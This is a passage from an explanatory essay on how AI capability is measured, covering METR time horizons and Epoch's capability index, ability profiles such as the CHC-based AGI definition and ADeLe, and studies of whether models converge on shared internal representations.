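A model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons are far shorter for real work at OpenAI and Google than for benchmark tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. Testers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to apply METR's figures to whole jobs, but METR itself has repeatedly warned against doing so.

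### Whose hours

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but people take very different amounts of time over the same task. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers did some tasks from METR's codebase about ten times as fast as its testers. If METR had timed only people that fast, a ten-hour task would have counted as a one-hour task, and every model's horizon would have been a tenth as long.

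The growth rate would have stayed the same, because dividing every horizon by ten does not affect how long it takes to double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion from METR's data. Plausible errors in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else and could change the doubling time.

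Even when the human times are right, doublings may not be equal steps for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's difficulty scale comes from an item response model, so it has the same problem with link functions as the ECI, but the nearly flat stretch would remain nearly flat under most reasonable link functions.

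Oddly, the fitted curve can also lower a model's main score, the 50% horizon, when the model makes fewer mistakes. If you change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, according to Lewis. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so removing them makes it steeper, and it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rises, as one would expect.

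### One picture with a transformed axis

The straight line of the ECI suggests steady progress, and the curve of the time horizon suggests an explosion. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Ho and colleagues had already found a formula that converts one into the other:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the original scale. GPT-5's C of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours, and the horizon doubles whenever C rises by 0.19, which is about 4.5 points on the current scale. Epoch AI gave a similar figure of roughly 5 points per doubling at the time of the index's launch. If a series of models had ECIs of 140, 145, 150 and 155, their horizons might be 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The same models would then form a straight line when plotted by ECI and an exponential curve when plotted by horizon.

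The conversion is approximate. Ho and colleagues fitted it to about 60% of the models for which they had both numbers and checked it on the rest. Overall, it explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85), which is close enough that the difference in shape is mostly due to the choice of axis.

The same thing happens within METR's own tests. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the tasks it completes. In each period, the share of tasks completed rises in a fairly straight line, while the horizon rises exponentially.

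A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that if a model gains the same number of rating points every year, its odds of success grow by the same factor every year. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds, so "AI is improving steadily" and "AI is improving exponentially" can both be true of the same results.

Lewis argues that the time horizon itself cannot be the axis closer to capability. The horizon rose by 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, while going from 1 minute to 293 takes 8.2.

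Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and the measurements are very uncertain at that level. On the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all earlier growth. But the argument does not depend on one model, because under steady exponential growth each doubling adds as much as there was before. If the doubling time is six months, growth over the last seven months always exceeds all the growth before it.

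This is a strong objection to treating the horizon as an amount of intelligence, but not to treating it as a length of time. If a company more than doubles the transistors on its chips, it adds more transistors than the old chip had, and nobody finds that paradoxical. It would be odd, though, to say that the chip had become more useful by the same amount. Lewis also admits that our intuitions could be wrong. We perceive brightness and loudness on something like a logarithmic scale, and we may perceive ability the same way.

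He suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task is multiplied, say by ten, each time the task gets one step harder for them. An adult recalls 7 × 8 in a second, while a child who has not learned it may need a minute to add it up. A problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon might take the same adult several months of study. Psychologists do find that completion times are spread out roughly on a logarithmic scale and that more able people are faster by a constant factor. If this is right, steady progress in the difficulty of tasks AI systems can do will look exponential when measured in human hours, and the shape of METR's graph partly reflects how human completion times grow with difficulty.

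That makes the logarithm of the horizon a better candidate for a scale with equal steps than the horizon itself, but it does not prove that the logarithm is right. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against the logarithm, at least for short tasks.

### The acceleration of 2024

If the two graphs show the same thing, they may also share the same distortions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest ECI began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Since Epoch AI and METR use different tests, the two findings seem to confirm each other. The release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 is an obvious cause. Epoch AI finds that models without such reasoning have since improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models overall.

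Lewis suspects that at least part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. Their slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average. The formula is supposed to correct for steeper slopes, but it cannot correct for a change in what the benchmarks measure. A shift towards tests that suit reasoning models would raise those models' scores even if no model had become more capable.

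METR's test set also combines different kinds of tasks. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks made up of many actions. A model with a 90% chance of getting each action right has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. At 95% per action, the chance is 36%, so a small improvement in single actions can triple the success rate on longer tasks. Lewis points out that progress on METR's tests sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short actions and moved on to the longer tasks.

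He calls this evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would indeed produce much the same data. Epoch AI also checked two narrower measures and found the acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML. Lewis's explanation predicts the WeirdML result, because WeirdML is a single benchmark throughout, but one benchmark may be unusual. Running the newer tests on more of the older models would help, though many of those models would score close to zero, where scores are least informative.

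### Time, text and money

Time is an attractive unit because everybody understands it, it has a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one. But measuring tasks by how long they take humans has an upper limit. An average physicist in 1915 might never have discovered general relativity, so that task may have no length in hours. Like the scale that ranks tasks by how rare success is among humans, this one can't measure tasks beyond human ability.

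In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. It would be measured before any further training, and it requires no human testers. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The blogger thezvi welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but objects that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in later training and that figures are hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently.

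Perplexity can miss large differences in capability. In OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Lewis compares such measures to human reaction time, which can be measured precisely and correlates with intelligence, although a person who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent.

Lewis thinks money may be the least bad unit. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. The amount customers are willing to pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic figures also need less interpretation. Most people would understand what it means for unemployment to double, but it is hard to know whether to worry about an ECI of 300.

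Time horizons have so far been a poor guide to economic value. They rose from about one hour to about five in 2025–26. Over the same period, METR's studies of software developers first found that AI made them 20% slower, then found, with many caveats, that it made them up to 20% faster. Revenue has grown much faster than that. One commenter calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. That is implausible, which suggests that exponential revenue growth is no safer to extrapolate than growth in time horizons.

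Prices also depend on things other than the model. If a second company released an identical model, competition would push the price down, but the first model would be as capable as before. Money can therefore measure a model's worth in a particular market, but not its intelligence.

Another commenter wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. If so, the dispute is mostly with people who use the graphs less carefully than their makers do. A third objected that even temperature is less simple than Lewis suggests. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so one could argue for a scale that spaces out the lowest temperatures. But physicists have a theoretical reason to prefer the Kelvin scale, and there is no comparable theory of capability. The commenter advised choosing an outcome that matters, finding measurements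 that predict it, and checking regularly whether they still do, none of which requires a unit of intelligence.

### Putting people on the index

Epoch AI's anchors and benchmark difficulties do not show how the models compare with humans. In 2026, researchers tried to find out by adding people to the ECI as test-takers, in nine groups ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They found that a single scale could not fit both people and models.

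Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. As long as the curve in the ECI's formula always rises, a test-taker with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so no choice of difficulties, slopes or link function can reproduce this pattern.

The researchers could still fit a single scale if they left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people. But those benchmarks are the best evidence against a single scale, so leaving them out hides the problem. They therefore gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one, and gave each benchmark four weights for how much it draws on each ability:

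score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D)

The θs are the abilities and the *a*s are the weights. The full version also allows for lucky guesses. With two abilities and a difficulty of 0, a person with 3 in puzzles and −1 in science would get 95% on a pure puzzle test and 27% on a pure science test. A model with 0 and 2 would get 50% and 88%, so each can now be ahead on one test. The four-ability version also did much better than the single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back, so it was not just using its extra numbers to fit noise.

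The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. By late summer 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 81% for experts and 22% for skilled people without special training, which is slightly below chance. The models' lead probably reflects how much they remember across many fields more than an ability to do science. The best models had probably passed average adults but not experts on abstract puzzles. On agentic tasks, they were roughly level with skilled generalists.

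People are still ahead on the fourth ability, which covers older question-and-answer tests. But nobody had run the tests that define it on the newest models, so this lead may not be real.

The four abilities rest on very little data. The researchers had scores for only 6% of all combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities until the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and made the analysis favour improvement from one version of a model to the next. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic tasks. In those runs, the date when models overtake the best humans moved by a few months to several years.

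## Scoring many abilities instead of one

The researchers who added people to Epoch's index derived its four abilities from the scores, and repeated runs gave different results. Another approach is to list the abilities first and then measure each one separately. This gives an ability profile, a set of scores that don't have to be added up. Two proposals from 2025 do this, one with a list made for people and the other with a list meant to suit machines as well.

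### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They measure this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory, which puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and define ten from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100 counts as AGI.

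| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each score combines narrower tests. To test memory storage, a grader might ask a model to repeat an address it was given earlier in the day. The retrieval score has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. To test for the latter, one question asks about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. Both models got four of the six points for fluency and none for accuracy.

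Only the ten broad abilities are weighted equally. Within them, calculus is worth two points and planning one. Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so they expect different graders to reach different totals. The gap between 27 and 57 is probably too large for this to matter, but a gap of two or three points would mean little.

### How weights change the order

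Imagine a rival to GPT-5 that also totals 57 points, but knows less and remembers more.

| | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics (out of 30) | Three kinds of memory (out of 30) | Other four abilities (out of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 8 | 20 | 57 |
| Rival | 14 | 22 | 21 | 57 |

If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 60% of the score and the other seven abilities share the remaining 40%, GPT-5 scores 74 and the rival scores 53. If the three kinds of memory make up the 60% instead, the rival scores 64 and GPT-5 scores 44. A school that wants help with exam questions might prefer the first weighting, and a doctor who wants an assistant that remembers patients might prefer the second.

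Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points could have perfect scores in nine abilities but be unable to store memories. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile, although the only scores in their abstract are the two totals.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the points lets a strength make up for a severe weakness. Fourati recalculates the scores with a range of averages, most of which penalise unevenness more than the ordinary one. An example is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Across the whole range, GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's profile of GPT-5 has one more point than the one above.)

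The stricter averages require another arbitrary choice. GPT-5 has a zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny number, and gets 16, which corresponds to a replacement of one millionth of full marks. A replacement of one hundredth would give 39. Fourati also points out that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit.

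Even researchers who start from the same theory of human abilities can disagree about a system's total score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from CHC theory and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A model that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50%, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with using a theory they cannot revise to suit themselves, but finds that they still had to decide how to weight and combine the abilities and how to adapt human tests to machines.

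### Jagged by human standards

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because the model does very well at some tasks and very badly at others that people find easy. For example, it gets full marks in mathematics but cannot remember yesterday's conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with workarounds, or "capability contortions." A model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of past events, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of material. People with poor memories also keep notebooks. Whether such aids should count depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model alone or the model with its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory.

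Humans also look jagged when measured against another system's strengths. Suppose a person can answer 300 questions on a general-knowledge test and recall 40 events from last week, while a model can answer 900 questions and recall 10 events. If the person's results count as 100%, the person has a flat profile and the model scores 300% and 25%. If the model's results count as 100%, the model has a flat profile and the person scores 33% and 400%. The ten-point limit in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme makes this harder to see, because a model that proved important new theorems every day would still get only 10 for mathematics.

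So a profile is jagged only relative to a standard. The human standard is still useful for many purposes, because people have designed most jobs for workers who can remember what happened last week. A system that can't will struggle in those jobs, however much it knows.

### Rating the tasks first

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start by rating tasks instead of models. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0 to 5, with examples. A task might be to predict where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket, after Anne moved it to a box while Sally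 was away. That task could be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, a language model, used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and the ratings they agreed on were close to GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues find a model's level on a scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and fitting a logistic curve. The model's level is where the curve crosses 50%, much as with METR's time horizon. Most questions require several abilities, so a wrong answer to a chemistry question might be due to the arithmetic in it. The researchers therefore use only questions at each level that make no higher demand on any other scale. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions, and the curve crossed 50% at 4.3.

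The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest ones 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its level would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of demand would be the same. Unlike a factor score or an ECI, the level also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

Levels above 5 are less reliable because the guides do not distinguish demands beyond that point. The researchers fit the rest of the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, and give this assumption as much weight as all the data combined.

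They also describe their scales as ratio scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can do a level-2 task, one in 100 a level-3 task, and one in 1,000 a level-4 task. This makes levels on different scales roughly comparable, but "twice the demand" still depends on where the count begins. A level-4 task has twice the demand of a level-2 task on their scales, and would have three times the demand on Romero and colleagues' scale, which uses the logarithm of the same shares and would put the two tasks at levels 3 and 1.

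### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Zhou and colleagues tested their ratings by training a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's demands on each scale and how hard its answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. They compared the ratings with two methods that work directly from the question text.

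| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where predictions are most useful. But a predictor that ranks one pair in four in the wrong order is only a rough guide to whether a particular answer will be right.

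*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, and Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts new results with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 88% is probably the AUROC for familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models in the 2025 version, rather than the share of correct predictions. The two measures can differ. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

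Models of similar overall strength can also have different profiles. Larger models tend to have higher levels for knowledge, while models trained to reason in many steps gain most in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters got 70% of all the questions right, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times as large, got 68%. If they follow the general pattern, the DeepSeek model owed more of its score to reasoning and the Llama model more to knowledge.

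Good predictions do not show that models have exactly 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their measures predicted success almost as well as all of them. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts results. That is sensible advice for making predictions, but if several lists predict about equally well, their success cannot establish which one is correct.

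### Which abilities belong on the list

The ADeLe Team prefers to list abilities in advance because it distrusts factor analysis of AI benchmarks. The team thinks factor analysis works for people because human abilities change slowly and psychologists spent decades making their tests diverse. AI models change every few months, and their benchmarks cover much less. Factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models in a sample have or all lack, so it might never reveal that none of them can store memories.

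This is a good objection, but models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, which the team denies. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 for knowledge and 4, 5 and 6 for memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor describes all the differences between the models, but all three are jagged in the same way by human standards.

A list made in advance contains only what its makers thought to include. CHC theory describes how people differ from each other, and AI systems may differ in other ways. For example, Ilić and Gignac expected language models' scores to divide into four human-like abilities, but the scores did not. Zhou and colleagues drew on research into animals and machines as well as people, and consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities 20 of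 their 100 points. ADeLe also relies on people for its levels, so it has the same upper limit as Romero and colleagues' scale.

Researchers are still extending these lists. Google DeepMind proposed another set of abilities in March 2026, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to study what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. The project's page, *ADeLe v1.0*, hosted by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has a call for other researchers to contribute new questions and levels. ADeLe needs harder questions because OpenAI's o1 already answered 84% of the original set correctly.

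### Generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. The three researchers, who had earlier distinguished intelligence realists from pluralists, point out that models that do better on ARC-AGI do not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They define generality as a model's average performance over an environment of tasks, and argue that this definition does not require a fixed set of tasks that represent intelligence or a hidden capacity behind them.

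In one illustration, three engineers each try to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three games, and it learns them all. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and that robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all the games and fails because the games require incompatible designs.

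The comparison is unfair to the second engineer, whose robot never practised polo. A better test would be a fourth game that none of the robots had practised, such as tennis. According to Dhar and colleagues, the first robot learns a representation that transfers flexibly between the games, which sounds rather like athletic intelligence. The average also requires someone to decide how much each game counts, just as a total of ten abilities does.

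Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at very hard tasks and another at trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure, based on how widely a system's successes spread across levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, generality = 1 / S

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. The formula gives these results for three imaginary systems:

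| System | Tasks it solves | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| A | all tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 0.31 |
| B | half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, none above | 0.15 |
| C | all tasks up to difficulty 10, none above | 0.11 |

If tasks are spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, A and B have the same average, and A is more general because it is reliable up to a clear limit. But C ranks last in generality even though it can do everything A and B can do. The formula lowers a system's generality when it learns to solve harder problems, so evaluators would still need a separate measure of capability.

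## Whether different models learn the same internal representations

Two models can have the same ability profile and still work quite differently inside, like the two networks that add hours on a clock. Separately trained networks are often more alike than those two. In 2015, for example, two researchers joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with only a simple adapter between them, and the combined network still performed well.

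*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) generalizes findings like this, proposing that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when larger networks were getting better at many tasks and nobody knew quite why. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects behind them. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that give rise to both are the objects. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text would come to represent the world in the same way.

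### Comparing models by shared neighbours

A representation is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit in a layer. Researchers cannot compare two models' lists number by number, because one model may have 768 units and the other 4,096, and unit 12 in one has no particular connection with unit 12 in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs the models treat as similar. For each photograph in a collection, they find the ten others whose lists are closest to its own in model A, and the ten closest in model B. If the two sets have four photographs in common, the overlap is 0.4. The models' alignment is the average overlap across all the photographs, which lies between 0 and 1.

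They applied this measure to 78 vision models that differed in design, data and training method. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had closely aligned representations, while the representations of weak models varied much more.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. It measured how far the two kinds of model placed the same items near each other. For example, if a vision model places a picture of a lighthouse near pictures of harbours, a language model matches it by placing the lighthouse's caption near the captions of those harbours. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely.

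Even so, the highest alignment was only about 0.16. With ten neighbours per picture, the two models would share 1.6 neighbours on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures, so the agreement is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably arises because captions leave out most of what a picture contains, since more detailed captions raised the alignment.

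### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence between models: many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity. Every task a model must do well rules out some representations. A model that only has to separate day from night could use the brightness of the image, but far fewer representations will work if it must also recognise animals and judge distances. Capacity matters because, if there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to get close to it, while small ones may learn different approximations. A large network could also fit the same data in many complicated ways, but networks tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers suggest that this tendency grows with size.

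The last two causes depend on a single representation being best or simplest. Which representation is simplest may depend on the network's design, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the reference machine, so two kinds of network could learn different solutions, each the simplest for its own design. Convergence may also have a social cause, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Developers use similar hardware, copy each other's designs and often aim for human-like performance. Similarity that arose this way might disappear if developers tried other approaches.

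The argument also applies only to systems that do many tasks. Huh and colleagues do not expect a program that predicts protein shapes to have much in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

### Centred kernel alignment and its baseline

Many studies use another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose two models process the same *n* inputs. Write each model's activity as a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit, and subtract each column's average. If the two tables are X and Y, then

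CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX measures how strongly each unit in one model rises and falls with each unit in the other. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The denominator applies the same calculation within each model, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If each model had a single unit, CKA would be the square of the correlation between the two units, so a correlation of 0.5 would give 0.25. CKA uses the similarity of every pair of inputs, including very dissimilar ones, while the neighbour measure uses only the closest.

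Two unrelated models can have a CKA of 0.5, which could be mistaken for substantial agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the score for unrelated models grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. If the activity is pure noise, CKA is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*), where *d* is the number of units in each model and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for models with 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096. Two long lists of random numbers almost never resemble each other, so in both models each input is similar only to itself, and CKA counts this as agreement. The neighbour measure has a chance level of about 0.01 here, however many units the models have.

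Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance. Since larger models tend to be wider and deeper, their scores can rise with size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

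Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs, for example pairing the lighthouse picture with the caption of a train. They do this many times and set the zero point at a score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If the raw score is 0.6 and this threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. When they report the best match between layers, they also search for the best match in every shuffled version.

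Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models with 204 pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. For example, two models may both place the lighthouse closest to the harbour, but one may put them twice as far apart as the other does. They call their conclusion the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also have the same neighbours.

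The correction does not prove that models arrange inputs differently overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in range. CKA depends on the sizes of similarities, while the neighbour measure depends only on their order. Models might also place distant inputs in the same order but at different distances.

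Alignment also depends on the test inputs, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasises. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a lighthouse picture may be the few others that show a coast, but among millions, the models would have to agree on which lighthouses are most alike. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found much weaker agreement between images and text when there were millions of candidates.

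### Vision models and the visual cortex

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from comparing vision models with brains. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave vision models thousands of photographs that people had viewed during brain scans. They fitted a linear formula to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's representation, then tested it on photographs they had not used for fitting. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the best score that the noise in the scans allows.

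They compared the models with each other in the same way, by predicting one model's representation from another's. Models that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, were more similar to each other and to the human visual cortex. The number of units cannot easily explain this, because a formula fitted to unrelated representations would fail on new photographs. But a linear formula can stretch a representation in some directions and shrink it in others, so it can predict one model from another even if the two disagree on the distances between photographs.

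Yu and colleagues trace the pattern to local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an input's close neighbours are spread out. It can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are scattered evenly, doubling the distance from one of them takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, which has dimension 2, and eight times as many in a solid block, which has dimension 3. Models with a lower local dimension were more similar to each other and to the brain, and were better at recognising objects. Larger models and more training data lowered the dimension. This fits the idea of a bias towards simplicity, but the evidence is correlational, and good training might produce both the low dimension and the similarity.

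*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) breaks down the representations of 162 vision models into separate dimensions and counts how often each reappears in other models. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgments of which objects are similar. But the models' size, performance, design, objective and training data did not explain why some dimensions were widely shared, which casts doubt on the proposed causes of convergence. If capability made models converge, performance should have helped to explain the sharing. Yu and colleagues did find a connection with performance, but they measured how well whole representations predict each other, so the two results may be compatible.

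### Trained and untrained language models

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, and also compared untrained networks with random weights, a control that most comparisons lack. It calculated CKA from each network's activity at the last token of each of 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The neighbour measure was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, so the number of units is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

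A network with random weights contains no information about the world, so a CKA of 0.864 is not by itself evidence of a shared model of reality. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common design and that training makes them less similar.

Untrained networks could represent questions more alike than trained models do without having more knowledge in common. They probably pass on little more than surface features of the text, such as its words and length, so two untrained networks could both represent a pair of questions as similar because both questions are long. Training makes a model represent what the questions mean, and models can differ more in how they represent meaning. The comparison also does not test the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, which concerns trained models of different ability.

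Usama and Chang also found that similarity falls sharply partway through a model's layers. For each model, they looked for the first layer whose activity let a simple classifier predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before this point ("pre-decision") and 0.274 in the later ones ("post-decision"), and nearly all pairs of models showed a large drop. Chen and colleagues repeat these two figures from Usama and Chang's experiment to support their own hypothesis.

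The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. A classifier may detect that a model will fail long before the model has settled on an answer, and all the measurements were taken before the model had written anything. The same paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision.

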